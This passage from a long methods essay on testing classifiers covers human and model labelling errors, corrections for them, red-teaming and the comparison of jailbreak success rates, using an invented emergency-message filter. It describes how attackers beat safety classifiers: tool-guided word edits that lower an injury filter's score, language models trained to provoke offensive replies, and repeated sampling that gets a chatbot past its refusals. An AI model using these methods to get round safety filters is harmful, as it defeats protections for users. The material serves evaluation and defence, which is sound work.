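The study also tested two automated validators, which could save people much of this work. Both use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is usually poor for pictures unlike the training data, so the validators reject pictures with poor reconstructions. The validators' labels matched people's on 78 percent of the pictures on average. This is a weak result because most of the pictures were valid, although Riccio and Tonella call it a good match. A validator that accepted everything would have been right 96 percent of the time on MNIST and 81 percent on SVHN, while the better of the two scored 83 and 76 percent.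 On ImageNet, both validators accepted everything.

The validators did worst on MNIST pictures from DeepXplore, which changes brightness and adds patches. People considered 75 of these pictures valid and 18 invalid. The better validator rejected 60 of the valid pictures and accepted all 18 invalid ones. MNIST digits have a black background, so a readable digit on grey is unlike anything in the training data. A similar test for messages would probably discard the emergencies in rhyming verse, and it couldn't detect that a label had changed.

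In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative adversarial network (GAN, the family that includes StyleGAN) and a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise. They gave each generator 100 starting pictures per task and kept those that the classifier got right. An evolutionary search then altered the latent vectors until the classifier's answer changed or 250 rounds had passed.

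For this study, 364 crowdworkers judged the pictures, again with two people judging each picture. Disputed pictures stayed in the total and counted as not valid, so the validity rates are stricter than Riccio and Tonella's. The table shows the runs that started with larger changes to the latent vectors. The percentages in the last column are shares of the valid pictures.

| Task | Generator | Misclassified pictures | Valid | Valid and still in the original class |
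|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 73 (74%) | 36 (49%) |
| | GAN | 96 | 67 (70%) | 42 (63%) |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 35 (40%) | 12 (34%) |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 26 (39%) | 8 (31%) |
| | GAN | 83 | 30 (36%) | 15 (50%) |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 22 (23%) | 4 (18%) |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 12 (31%) | 4 (33%) |
| | GAN | 69 | 22 (32%) | 5 (23%) |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 54 (62%) | 37 (69%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 (100%) | 9 (64%) |
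| | GAN | 85 | 71 (84%) | 23 (32%) |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 82 (94%) | 46 (56%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | VAE | 25 | 20 (80%) | 15 (75%) |
| | GAN | 99 | 86 (87%) | 44 (51%) |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 73 (100%) | 63 (86%) |

People confirmed 363 of these 1,104 apparent failures, or about a third. The diffusion model was far ahead on CIFAR-10, with 37 real failures compared with 5 for the GAN. That is about seven times as many, although the paper's text gives the figure as 32 times. The diffusion model came last on the two datasets of digits.

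Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger changes make the pictures less valid or less likely to keep their label. The totals roughly support this, since smaller changes gave 271 real failures out of 715, or 38 percent. The diffusion model on SVHN is an exception, producing 15 real failures out of 66 with smaller changes and 4 out of 95 with larger ones.

### How labelling errors swamp rare failures

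People make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose readers check 300,000 random messages and catch all 15 on which the filter failed. They also report a failure on 0.1 percent of the messages that the filter handled correctly, perhaps because they took a joke for an emergency, which adds about 300 false failures. Only about 5 percent of the 315 reported failures are real, and the apparent failure rate is 21 times the true one.

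Now suppose the readers check 2,000 boundary inputs, 100 of which are true failures. These messages are harder to judge, so assume a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, fifty times as high as before. That adds about 95 false failures to the 100 real ones. The list is much more useful even though the readers are much less accurate, because failures are much more common among the boundary inputs.

Overlooked failures distort the count far less than false alarms do. If the readers miss one true failure in ten, the count from the random sample falls by one or two. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about Pinterest's daily estimate of the share of views that go to content that breaks its policies. If one view in 1,000 is a violation, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes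 about half of the reported violations false. But a developer who wants to repair failures may care more about the overlooked ones, since they never reach the list.

The simplest way to correct labeling errors in the random sample is to have a second person reread the 315 reported failures, about 0.1 percent of the original work. This should remove most of the slips. It won't remove errors that both readers make because they misunderstand the guidelines in the same way, and it won't recover failures the first reader overlooked.

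### Correcting the count

A developer who knows how often the readers err can also correct the total. Let $\theta$ be the true share of failures in a set of inputs, $r$ the probability that a reader reports a true failure, and $f$ the probability that a reader reports a failure where there is none. On average, the reported share is

$$q = r\theta + f(1-\theta),$$

and solving for the true share gives

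$$\theta = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. Suppose the readers of the boundary inputs catch 90 percent of the true failures. They report 90 real failures and 95 false ones, so $q$ is 0.0925. The formula gives $(0.0925-0.05)/(0.90-0.05) = 0.05$, which is the true rate of 100 failures in 2,000.

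For the random messages, the correction is useless even if the developer knows the error rates exactly. The number of false alarms varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 17, which is larger than the 15 real failures to be detected. If the readers raise fewer false alarms than expected, the estimate can be negative. In practice, the developer also has to measure $f$. Measuring it to within half of the filter's failure rate would take about 6 million messages that they know the filter handled correctly.

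The corrected estimate also becomes unstable when $r$ is close to $f$, meaning that readers report failures almost as often where there are none as where there are some (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With $r$ at 0.10 and $f$ at 0.05, for example, the formula multiplies any error in $q$ by 20.

The developer must measure the error rates on the same kind of input that the formula is applied to. If they measured $f$ on ordinary messages, got 0.1 percent and used that for the boundary inputs, the formula would give about 200 failures, twice the real number. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by having people check items from the random sample used for the estimate. They apply the correction only when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's labels drift too far from people's.

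*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how little calibration data there can be. It corrects the output of a model that classified pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper as similar or not. The model was right on 91 of 94 pairs that people considered dissimilar, so its false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 percent. The correction also assumes that the error rates hold for pairs of human reviews, which the calibration set did not include. The study describes this assumption as untested.

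Even a perfect correction changes only the total. It doesn't identify which 90 of the 185 reported boundary failures are real, so a developer who wants to fix those still needs people to reread all 185.

### When readers disagree

Near a boundary, two people may label an input differently because one of them made a mistake or because the guidelines don't settle the case, so both labels can be defensible. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) reserves the word "error" for labels that someone chose for a bad reason, such as a lapse of attention or a misread instruction.

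*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into those caused by difficult items, by lasting differences between labellers and by passing conditions such as fatigue. Showing labellers some messages twice, without telling them, helps separate these causes. A labeller who changes their answers on plainly worded messages is probably careless or tired. If one labeller always treats breathlessness as an emergency and another never does, they probably differ in medical knowledge or in how they understand the guidelines. If several careful labellers disagree about the same message, the likely cause is the message or the rule.

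Having two people label each message and a third settle disputes, as in the filter's labelling procedure, should catch most careless labels. The developer can also mix in messages with obvious answers. Both image studies included a picture with an obvious answer in every survey and rejected workers who got it wrong.

But a lone dissenter may be the only person who noticed something. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two reviewers independently looked for defects in 80 conversations with an assistant that takes food and drink orders. They agreed on 72 conversations, but one reported defects in 15 and the other in only 9. In seven of the eight disputed cases, one reviewer had found a genuine defect that the other had missed. A third reviewer who only adds a vote could easily miss such a defect too. The third reviewer should instead decide after both have said which words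 in the message and which part of the guidelines they relied on.

A third reader can break a tie caused by an unclear rule, but the next similar message will split the readers again. For example, the guidelines don't cover the earlier message that says Dad's "breathing sounds odd". An "unsure" option lets readers report this gap instead of guessing. Whoever owns the guidelines can then add a sentence such as "Pass on any message that describes unusual breathing, even if the writer isn't worried."

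After a sentence is added to the labeling guidelines, the readers have to relabel every message it affects, including those they had agreed on. Relabeling can raise the failure count even though the filter hasn't changed, so the developer should record which version of the guidelines each count used.

Adding a sentence for every dispute can make the guidelines too long, though. In interviews for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), one practitioner said that annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines. Another described the opposite problem, in which the guidelines never strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", so labellers interpreted the word differently.

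Until someone settles the unclear cases, the developer can report a range. If the readers confirm 100 failures and are unsure about another 60, the boundary set contains between 100 and 160 failures. Dropping the disputed inputs would hide this uncertainty, and in a boundary test those inputs may be the ones closest to the boundary. Riccio and Tonella dropped the disputed pictures, which made up between 24 and 32 percent of each tool's SVHN output.

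Experts can find some gaps in the labelling guidelines before large-scale labelling begins. *Co-DETECT* starts with draft guidelines and 500 to 1,000 texts. A language model labels each text and gives its confidence in the label. Where confidence is low, it also writes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that." The software groups similar cases, usually 10 to 20 at a time, and a reasoning model writes a more general rule for each group and merges overlapping rules. An expert then chooses which rules to add to the guidelines, and the labelling model labels the texts again.

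Ten people tried it on their own research data, though five were co-authors of the paper. Nine said it might help them find edge cases they hadn't known about, and four worried that it was still missing some. Three of the users checked 41 texts and found that the proposed descriptions fitted 33.

One round of codebook revision also improved GPT-4.1's labels on three public datasets. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positives it finds with the share of its positive labels that are right, rose from 0.21 to 0.25 for hate speech and from 0.28 to 0.30 for negative emotions. For positive emotions it rose from 0.03 to 0.33, mainly because the original codebook had led the model to miss nearly all of them. All three scores are still low, and the study did not measure whether people agreed more often after the revision.

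*Co-DETECT* also depends on the model's stated confidence. The paper warns that the resulting rules may reinforce the model's own biases, so it says experts must verify them. For the emergency filter, the method might well find the gap about odd breathing, but like other methods guided by uncertainty, it would probably miss mistakes the model makes confidently.

### Using a language model as the labeller

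A language model can label far more inputs than people can. At Pinterest, using one cut the cost of labelling by a factor of more than 10 and the time by a factor of about 15. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single trained reviewer, using items that policy experts had already labelled. The table shows the differences in percentage points for one policy area.

| Labeller | Violations caught | False-alarm rate |
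|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Majority of three models | −5.0 | −2.7 |

Only the majority of three people did better than the single reviewer on both measures, though newer models may well do better than the ones in the table. Every labeler in the table fell far short of the accuracy that rare failures require. The single reviewer's false-alarm rate must have been at least 2.7 percent on these items, because a false-alarm rate can't fall below zero.

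A model that grades outputs can agree with people overall and still have a high false-alarm rate. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model that graded answers to legal questions agreed with people on 88.3 percent of the answers but rejected 15 percent of the answers people considered correct. That might be tolerable when 28 percent of the answers are wrong, as they were here, but the same rate would produce 45,000 false failures on the 300,000 random messages.

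Models also differ in the kind of mistake they make. In *UDHRBench* (2026), where models judge whether responses violate human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's safety filter also stopped it from judging a disproportionate number of the bad responses. A developer should therefore have a person check any response that a model doesn't judge, since these may include the worst failures.

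Models that catch more cases often raise many false alarms too. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested models on finding illicit financial transactions. Most of those that had no examples to learn from flagged nearly three times as many transactions as were actually illicit. On the benchmark's selected cases, GPT-OSS-120B correctly flagged 410 illicit transactions that a conventional classifier had missed, but it also flagged 2,064 legitimate ones that the classifier had cleared.

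Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when a corrected model judge is worth using at all. Suppose a developer can afford a fixed number of human labels. They can spend them directly on a random sample, or use them to measure the judge's error rates and then let the judge label an unlimited number of inputs. If the judge has the same accuracy $a$ on failures and non-failures, and the number of human labels is large, the judge gives the more precise estimate only when

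$$\frac{a(1-a)}{(2a-1)^2} \le \theta(1-\theta).$$

If a judge is 99 percent accurate, the failure rate has to be above about 1 percent. At the filter's rate of 5 in 100,000, the judge would have to be about 99.995 percent accurate. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges met the researchers' condition when predicting which chatbot response people would prefer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on an easier benchmark.

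A model judge's findings also have to affect whether a conversation passes. Zhang and colleagues studied the automated quality gate for their company's ordering assistant. The gate passed all 100 test conversations in which a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. Because it reported no failures, the correction formula can't recover any of those defects. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the model behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, mostly about the cart or the order confirmation. The gate ignored the model's notes and scores, and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The paper's title describes this gate, although it suggests that a model judge catches one defect in five.

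For rare failures, a model is more useful for screening than for replacing people. If it flags 95 percent of the failures in the 300,000 random messages and 1 percent of the other messages, people have to read about 3,000 messages and should find 14 of the 15 failures. The boundary set is small enough for people to read in full. At the 12 cents per review that WANLI's crowdworkers received, two readings of 2,000 inputs would cost $480, though trained medical readers would cost more.

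The weak point of screening is the 95 percent figure. The random sample has too few failures to measure it, so the developer would have to estimate it from the 100 confirmed failures in the boundary set, where the screening model may perform differently. The estimate will also be too high if the screening model and the filter tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both could miss an overdose mentioned in passing, and then no person would read the message.

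## Red-teaming, and how its finds compare with those from boundary inputs

Each result affects what a red team tries next, so the team can find weaknesses that nobody thought to ask a generator for, such as the emergency filter's trouble with rhyming verse. Suppose a tester types "Dad won't wake up", which the filter scores at 0.97 and passes on. "Dad's out cold lol, can't wake him" gets 0.61. "Dad's out cold lol, can't wake him, more pizza for us" gets 0.31, so the filter misses it. The tester now suspects that the filter misses emergencies when they are described jokingly, and spends the next hour testing that.

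Boundary searches such as Mimicry's also use feedback, but they look for inputs on which the model is uncertain. A red team looks for any wrong answer, including those the model gives with complete confidence.

### People, tools and attacking models

Red teams differ mainly in what they search over and how much they learn from each attempt.

| Attacker | What it searches over | What it learns from an attempt |
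|---|---|---|
| People working unaided | Anything they think to write | The model's answer, and sometimes its score |
| People with tools | Their own ideas, plus edits or tests that a program suggests | Often also which words matter and which edits would lower the score |
| Language models | Whatever the attacking model is likely to write | A classifier's verdict on each reply |

People working without tools can draw on humour and local knowledge, but every attempt takes thought. Tools such as AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced in 2022, reduce that effort. In AdaTest, a language model repeatedly proposes tests, using earlier results to move towards failures, and a person checks its proposals. According to the survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), AdaTest made users 5 to 10 times as effective at finding bugs.

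Some of that benefit probably comes from the feedback itself. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) presents AdaVision, a similar tool for models that classify images, detect objects or write captions. People found significantly more failures with it than with a non-adaptive version.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used language models for the whole search. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and they also used Gopher to write the attacks. They gave it the start of a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone" and sampled half a million different questions. The chatbot answered each one, and a smaller model classified the reply as offensive or not.

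The judge flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7 percent. This is the failure rate for questions Gopher tends to generate, and the rate for questions people ask may be very different. It also includes false alarms, which would number nearly 5,000 if the judge wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless replies.

Perez and colleagues then used the failures to produce harder questions. They showed Gopher some of the failures as examples, fine-tuned it on them, and finally trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for provoking offensive replies. The most aggressive training raised the success rate to over 40 percent, but 78 percent of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

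In 1,000 attempts, the plain list would yield about 37 flagged replies and the trained attacker over 400, perhaps 300 of them from variations on one question. A developer who wants to know what kinds of failure exist might learn more from the 37. Current models write far better attacks than Gopher did, but rewarding an attacker only for success still encourages it to repeat whatever works.

Milder training produced questions about as difficult and diverse as those that paid human attackers had written for an earlier dataset. Of the human-written questions, 36 percent were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 percent for the plain list and at most 19 percent after reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models focus on different failures. That is plausible, but this comparison covers only the questions, not how many failures people and models both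 found.

### The Redwood injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an unusually thorough attempt to break and repair a filter, mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The system had to write the next sentence of a story without introducing an injury to anyone in it. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected those that seemed to introduce illness, death, or an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. A failure was a sentence that introduced one of these harms but got past the classifier.

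The researchers trained the baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, each containing three sentences of fan fiction and a proposed continuation. Three rounds of attack followed, and after each one they trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

In the first round, contractors wrote excerpts by hand and watched the classifier's score. They could submit an excerpt if they believed it contained an injury but the classifier gave that a probability below 5 percent. GPT-3 then paraphrased their submissions, and the researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier classified as safe. In the last round, contractors edited existing excerpts with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that would lower the score most.

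People then labelled the results. The table covers the excerpts that went into training.

| Source of the excerpts | Excerpts | Share labelled injurious | Approximate number injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors writing by hand | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2,600 |
| Contractors using the tool | 4,904 | 62% | 3,000 |

Labeling a tool-assisted edit was about three times as likely to confirm a failure as labeling a paraphrase. The comparison is somewhat unfair to paraphrasing, because paraphrases that accidentally left out the injury were especially likely to get past the classifier. Paraphrases also needed almost no human writing. But every paraphrase started from something a person had already found, so this round was unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure.

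To test whether the training had helped, contractors used the tool to attack all four classifiers over 14 working days. Each contractor attacked one classifier a day, in random order and without knowing which it was. A successful attack took an average of 13 minutes against the baseline and 26 against the final classifier. In a smaller experiment, contractors without the tool needed 20 and 44 minutes, though the 44 is uncertain (95 percent interval 31 to 67). The three rounds of training therefore roughly doubled the time a successful attack took, while the tool reduced it by 35 to 41 percent.

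Most attacks aimed at the earlier classifiers failed against the final one. The attacks that succeeded against it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones rather than side effects of the training.

The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier they had fooled. The worst one against the baseline referred to a character's missing hand, while the worst one against the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. But ten examples is a small sample, and the contractors' finds mostly described indirect injuries to begin with. One of the researchers used the tool for about an hour and produced a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. A developer who had seen only the contractors' finds would have thought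 the filter safer than it was.

### Two or three misses in 2,447

Ziegler and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 100,033 excerpts that they had not selected for injuries. People labelled 2,447 of these as injurious. The classifier trained on hand-written attacks missed three, and each of the others, including the baseline, missed two. By this test, the classifier that took twice as long to break was no better than the baseline.

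These counts are too small to show which classifier has the lower miss rate. With two misses in 2,447, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.3 percent. If the training had halved the miss rate, the researchers would have expected two misses from the baseline and one from the final classifier, and chance could easily have reversed the order. To detect a halving reliably with a separate sample for each classifier, they would have needed about 45 misses from the weaker one, which would have required more than 2 million labelled excerpts. Running both classifiers on the same excerpts would reduce that number, but probably not to 100,000.

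The baseline also had little room to improve, because the researchers had made every classifier extremely cautious. In this test, the classifiers rejected any sentence they judged more than roughly 0.2 percent likely to involve an injury. They discarded about a quarter of the harmless sentences as a result, but readers hardly noticed any loss in story quality.

All nine misses came from the same four excerpts, one of which every classifier missed. The misses were borderline, and the researchers considered only one of the four excerpts clearly injurious.

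There may also have been no real difference to detect. At looser thresholds, where the classifiers missed more injuries, their error curves still looked much alike. Training on the attacks may not have changed how the classifiers handled ordinary stories, since many attacks didn't resemble ordinary stories. In one 23-minute session, an attacker edited a passage about a search for survivors until its score fell from 0.67 to 0.002. During the edits, the narrator's search for bodies became "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies".

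Finding failures by random sampling took far longer than finding them by attack. At least two people labelled each of the 100,033 excerpts, so at an assumed ten seconds per label, each of the baseline's two misses took about 280 hours of reading. An attacker needed 13 minutes to find one, not counting the time others spent confirming the injury. But Ziegler and colleagues could estimate a failure rate only from the random sample. They estimated that about 3 in 100,000 sentences that got past the baseline would contain an injury, with an interval from 0 to 7 that they consider too narrow.

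### What changes when people try to fool a model

The injury study compares attacks with random sampling. A developer might also wonder whether attackers find more than people who write new test questions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a relevant randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Crowdworkers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each. Some worked without a model. Others saw the answers of BERT or ELECTRA, two long-outdated language models, and earned 15 cents for every question the model got wrong, on top of 75 cents for the set of five.

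The bonus made little difference to how often BERT failed. On passages where at least one question had fooled it, BERT gave exactly the right answer to 29.6 percent of a random sample of the adversarial questions and to 32.5 percent of the ordinary ones. Some of the answers marked wrong were partly right, since only exact matches counted. BERT was weak enough that almost any new question had a good chance of fooling it. We can therefore learn little from this result about a filter that fails on 5 messages in 100,000, because people writing ordinary messages would find almost none of its failures.

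The bonus changed what people asked about. Of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an ordinary set of the same size. There were also fewer "who" questions (159, compared with 220) and more "what" questions (587, compared with 416). BERT was apparently good at dates and names, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about other things. A red team's finds are likely to be similarly skewed, because its members look where they have already succeeded.

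Kaushik and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether adversarial or ordinary questions make better training data. Training on adversarial questions generally helped with other adversarial tests, but BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets after training on ordinary ones.

That experiment used a single round of attacks against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds on natural language inference, the task WANLI also used. Three groups of crowdworkers wrote hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, 550 per group in each round. One group had no model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The final test had 979 examples that researchers had written without a model.

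After four rounds, the ordinary hypotheses produced the most accurate model. After 20, the group facing the retrained model had overtaken the others, and a model trained on its data made 26 percent fewer errors than one trained on the ordinary data. Each of its examples cost about twice as much, partly because they took longer to write. Workers fooled the retrained model less often as it improved, while their success rate against the fixed model stayed about the same.

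The advantage applied only to the ten paragraphs. On two outside datasets, training on any of the three collections gave about the same accuracy, so Wallace and colleagues' results don't really contradict the findings on question answering. Both experiments measure how useful failures are for retraining, which is only indirect evidence of how many failures each method finds. But they show that comparing methods at one budget is risky, since a study that stopped after four rounds would have found a different method best.

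*Dynabench* (2021), which presents a platform for collecting adversarial data, recommends testing models on both adversarial and ordinary inputs. It also predicts that attacks will cost more with each round as the models become harder to fool.

### A boundary search on a model that AdaTest had already debugged

*Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) comes closest to directly comparing red-teaming with boundary generation. It presents CoDev, a tool that helps a user teach a model one concept at a time, such as that religion in itself is neither positive nor negative. The user supplies a few labelled examples, and CoDev trains a small model on them. It then uses GPT-3 to generate more examples, favouring those on which the small model and the main model disagree. The user labels these, and CoDev retrains both models.

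The main model in this experiment judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Ribeiro and Lundberg had already used AdaTest to fix how it handled six concepts, and stopped only when new failures became hard to find. Starting from their examples, CoDev quickly found about five more kinds of bug for each concept, with many failures of each kind.

This is good evidence that a search can seem exhausted while many failures remain, but much weaker evidence that CoDev is the better search. CoDev started from AdaTest's examples, and nobody tried AdaTest on a model that CoDev had finished with. The two tools also had unequal budgets. Like CoDev, AdaTest has a language model write its tests, so the experiment compares two ways of steering a generator more than it compares red-teaming with generation.

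Disagreement between models is a useful signal only if somebody checks which model is right. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to attack their injury filter by rewarding it for excerpts that two classifiers scored very differently. Often one classifier was raising a false alarm and the other was correct, and the attacker's outputs also became repetitive. With CoDev, the user needs to provide only one label to resolve a false alarm.

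Disagreement isn't clearly a better guide than uncertainty, though. When Khani and Ribeiro chose examples from an existing pool instead of generating them, choosing by disagreement gave an average accuracy of 91.9 percent on one task, compared with 91.6 percent for uncertainty and 89.6 percent for random selection.

In a pilot study, four people used CoDev on concepts of their own. One of them tested a sentiment model on sentences about Islam and wrote examples that the model already classified correctly. In the first round, CoDev generated "Alice practices Islam daily", which the model had labelled negative. Over successive rounds, the suggestions came so close to the edge of each concept that the users could no longer tell which label was correct. At that point, generating more examples won't help until someone decides where the edge lies.

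No study appears to have counted the kinds of failure that a red team and a boundary generator each find when given the same model, labellers and budget.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Without such a study, a developer might compare the success rates that different researchers report for their methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often can't support the comparison. They focus on jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

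Researchers usually report attack success rate as the share of goals they achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. A goal might be to get a model to help with a phishing website. A method that makes more attempts at each goal can score higher even if its individual attempts are no better.

Their main example is a study in which Huang and colleagues attacked Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 percent for their own method, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The rival method, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and it achieved 31 percent. But GCG got one reply per request, after 500 steps of search. The new method got 392 replies per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. If a single reply has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least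 one harmful reply in 392 is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of this experiment. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20 percent at almost every setting, but with 49 replies it rose as the settings became more random. The extra randomness gave some nearly hopeless requests a small chance of success, and at least one of the 49 tries often succeeded.

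They also asked the smaller Llama 2 model each of 160 plain requests 50 times, without a jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83 percent of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on that model, the best scored 88 percent. The judges differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they make it doubtful that the sophisticated method added much.

The choice of requests also affects the results. That earlier comparison included ten requests that supposedly broke rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of them a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline, and two plainly acceptable. Answering the acceptable ones is not a failure, but that comparison counts those answers as successful attacks.

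A judge can make one system look worse than another even when the requests and attempts are identical. Suppose two systems each give a harmful reply half the time. For system A, the judge catches 76 percent of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 percent of the harmless ones. For system B, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on both, yet the measured attack success rates are 46 percent for A and 60 percent for B.

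Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that these objections don't apply to red-teaming meant only to show that a failure is possible. One confirmed example is enough for that, however many attempts it took.

### How to run a fair comparison

A developer comparing a red team with a boundary generator on the emergency filter would have to hold constant the factors identified in these objections.

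- **Failure definition.** Both teams need the same guidelines, the same version of the filter and the same number of tries per message.
- **Labellers.** The same readers should label all the messages in one shuffled pile, without knowing who or what wrote them. Otherwise, a reader who expects trickery from the red team may judge its messages differently.
- **Budget.** It should cover the testers' time, the cost of running the generator and the filter, and the labelling. The injury filter's 13 minutes per attack would be higher on this accounting, because they leave out the people who confirmed each find.
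- **Target population.** Both teams should write messages that the filter's users might plausibly send. If only the red team may submit gibberish, it has an easier task.

The outcome still depends on what the developer counts. In this invented example, the red team and the generator each cost $5,000. The red team finds emergencies written in verse, while the generator finds a mixture, including overdoses mentioned in passing and poisoning the writer hasn't noticed.

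| Measure | Red team | Boundary generator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 250 | 2,000 |
| Confirmed failures | 200 | 100 |
| Cost per failure | $25 | $50 |
| Failure classes | 1 | 12 |
| Failure classes per 1,000 labels | 4 | 6 |
| Cost per failure class | $5,000 | $417 |

The red team's failures cost half as much to find, but the generator finds twelve times as many kinds of failure. These counts depend on how the failures are grouped. For example, the red team's count doubles if failures involving limericks and sonnets are treated as separate kinds. Whoever groups the failures should therefore do so by probable cause, before learning whether the red team or the generator found them.

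Realism is partly a matter of judgement, but the message log helps by showing how often each kind of message appears. If two messages a day are in verse and forty mention an overdose in passing, the overdose messages deserve attention first. Small edits to logged messages will usually be realistic. Attacks that people refine word by word against a score may not be realistic, as with the mummified bodies.

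Severity hardly matters for a filter whose misses are all about equally bad, but for other systems people can rate the severity of each find. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models. In its user study, participants rated the severity of the bugs they had found. A new user who had written none of the tests then rated the same bugs, and the totals were almost identical. But consistent ratings don't show that the testers found the worst failures. For example, the contractors in the injury study missed a failure involving an exploding heart.

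The developer should also record which failure classes both teams found. If the red team's classes all appear on the generator's list, the red team has added little. Small overlap is a reason to keep both, and the amount of overlap can also help estimate how many classes neither team has found. Existing studies give almost no guidance on overlap. Human and generated questions differ in their offensive wording, which suggests low overlap, and CoDev found five kinds of bug that one search had missed, but neither result is a count of shared classes.

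Results also depend on the testers' imagination, so red-teaming needs several small teams to show how much the results vary. The generator also needs repeated runs with different seeds and instructions, because its output depends on what its developer thinks to supply.

Feedback can reduce that dependence. Khani and Ribeiro gave CoDev ten product reviews in which every mention of battery life was positive and every mention of skin was negative. GPT-3 soon wrote reviews that broke the pattern, because the models disagreed on those. Adding these reviews raised accuracy on a balanced set from 82.6 to 94.5 percent. Accuracy fell to 80.7 percent when the same number of reviews that followed the pattern were added instead. A highly accurate model labeled the reviews in place of users, so real users might do somewhat worse.

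Finally, the developer should compare the teams at several points in the budget, because a red team may start quickly and then repeat itself, or it may need weeks to learn where the filter is weak.

### When to use each

The people who write to the emergency filter want it to work. They write in a hurry, joke, or play things down. A few words often separate a harmless message from an emergency. Boundary inputs based on real messages work well here, and the developer can aim them at each line in the guidelines, including any sentence the company has just added.

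Some users will try to get past a filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions. They can rephrase a request after every refusal and need only one success, so the filter's miss rate on ordinary messages is a very poor measure of this danger. The injury filter's baseline missed only 2 of 2,447 ordinary injuries, yet a contractor with the right tool could beat it in 13 minutes. To test a filter against determined users, the developer needs a red team with at least the tools, time and number of attempts that a real attacker would have. The red team also has to test the filter again after each repair, because attackers will look for a way around the repair. Forecasts from early attempts can help the developer divide the budget between lines of attack.

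The emergency filter still needs a small red team to look for unexpected weaknesses. The developer could pay testers for each new kind of failure rather than for each message, since the crowdworkers who earned a bonus for each wrong answer came to favour questions that earned it. Once a tester discovers the problem with verse, the generator can write a few hundred more poems, some about emergencies and some about harmless events, to test whether the rhyme, the line breaks or the old-fashioned wording causes the misses.

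## What a coverage claim assumes about the tail

After several months of boundary inputs and red-teaming, the developer of the emergency filter will want to say that the tests cover the ways it can fail. People use "coverage" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### Three meanings of coverage

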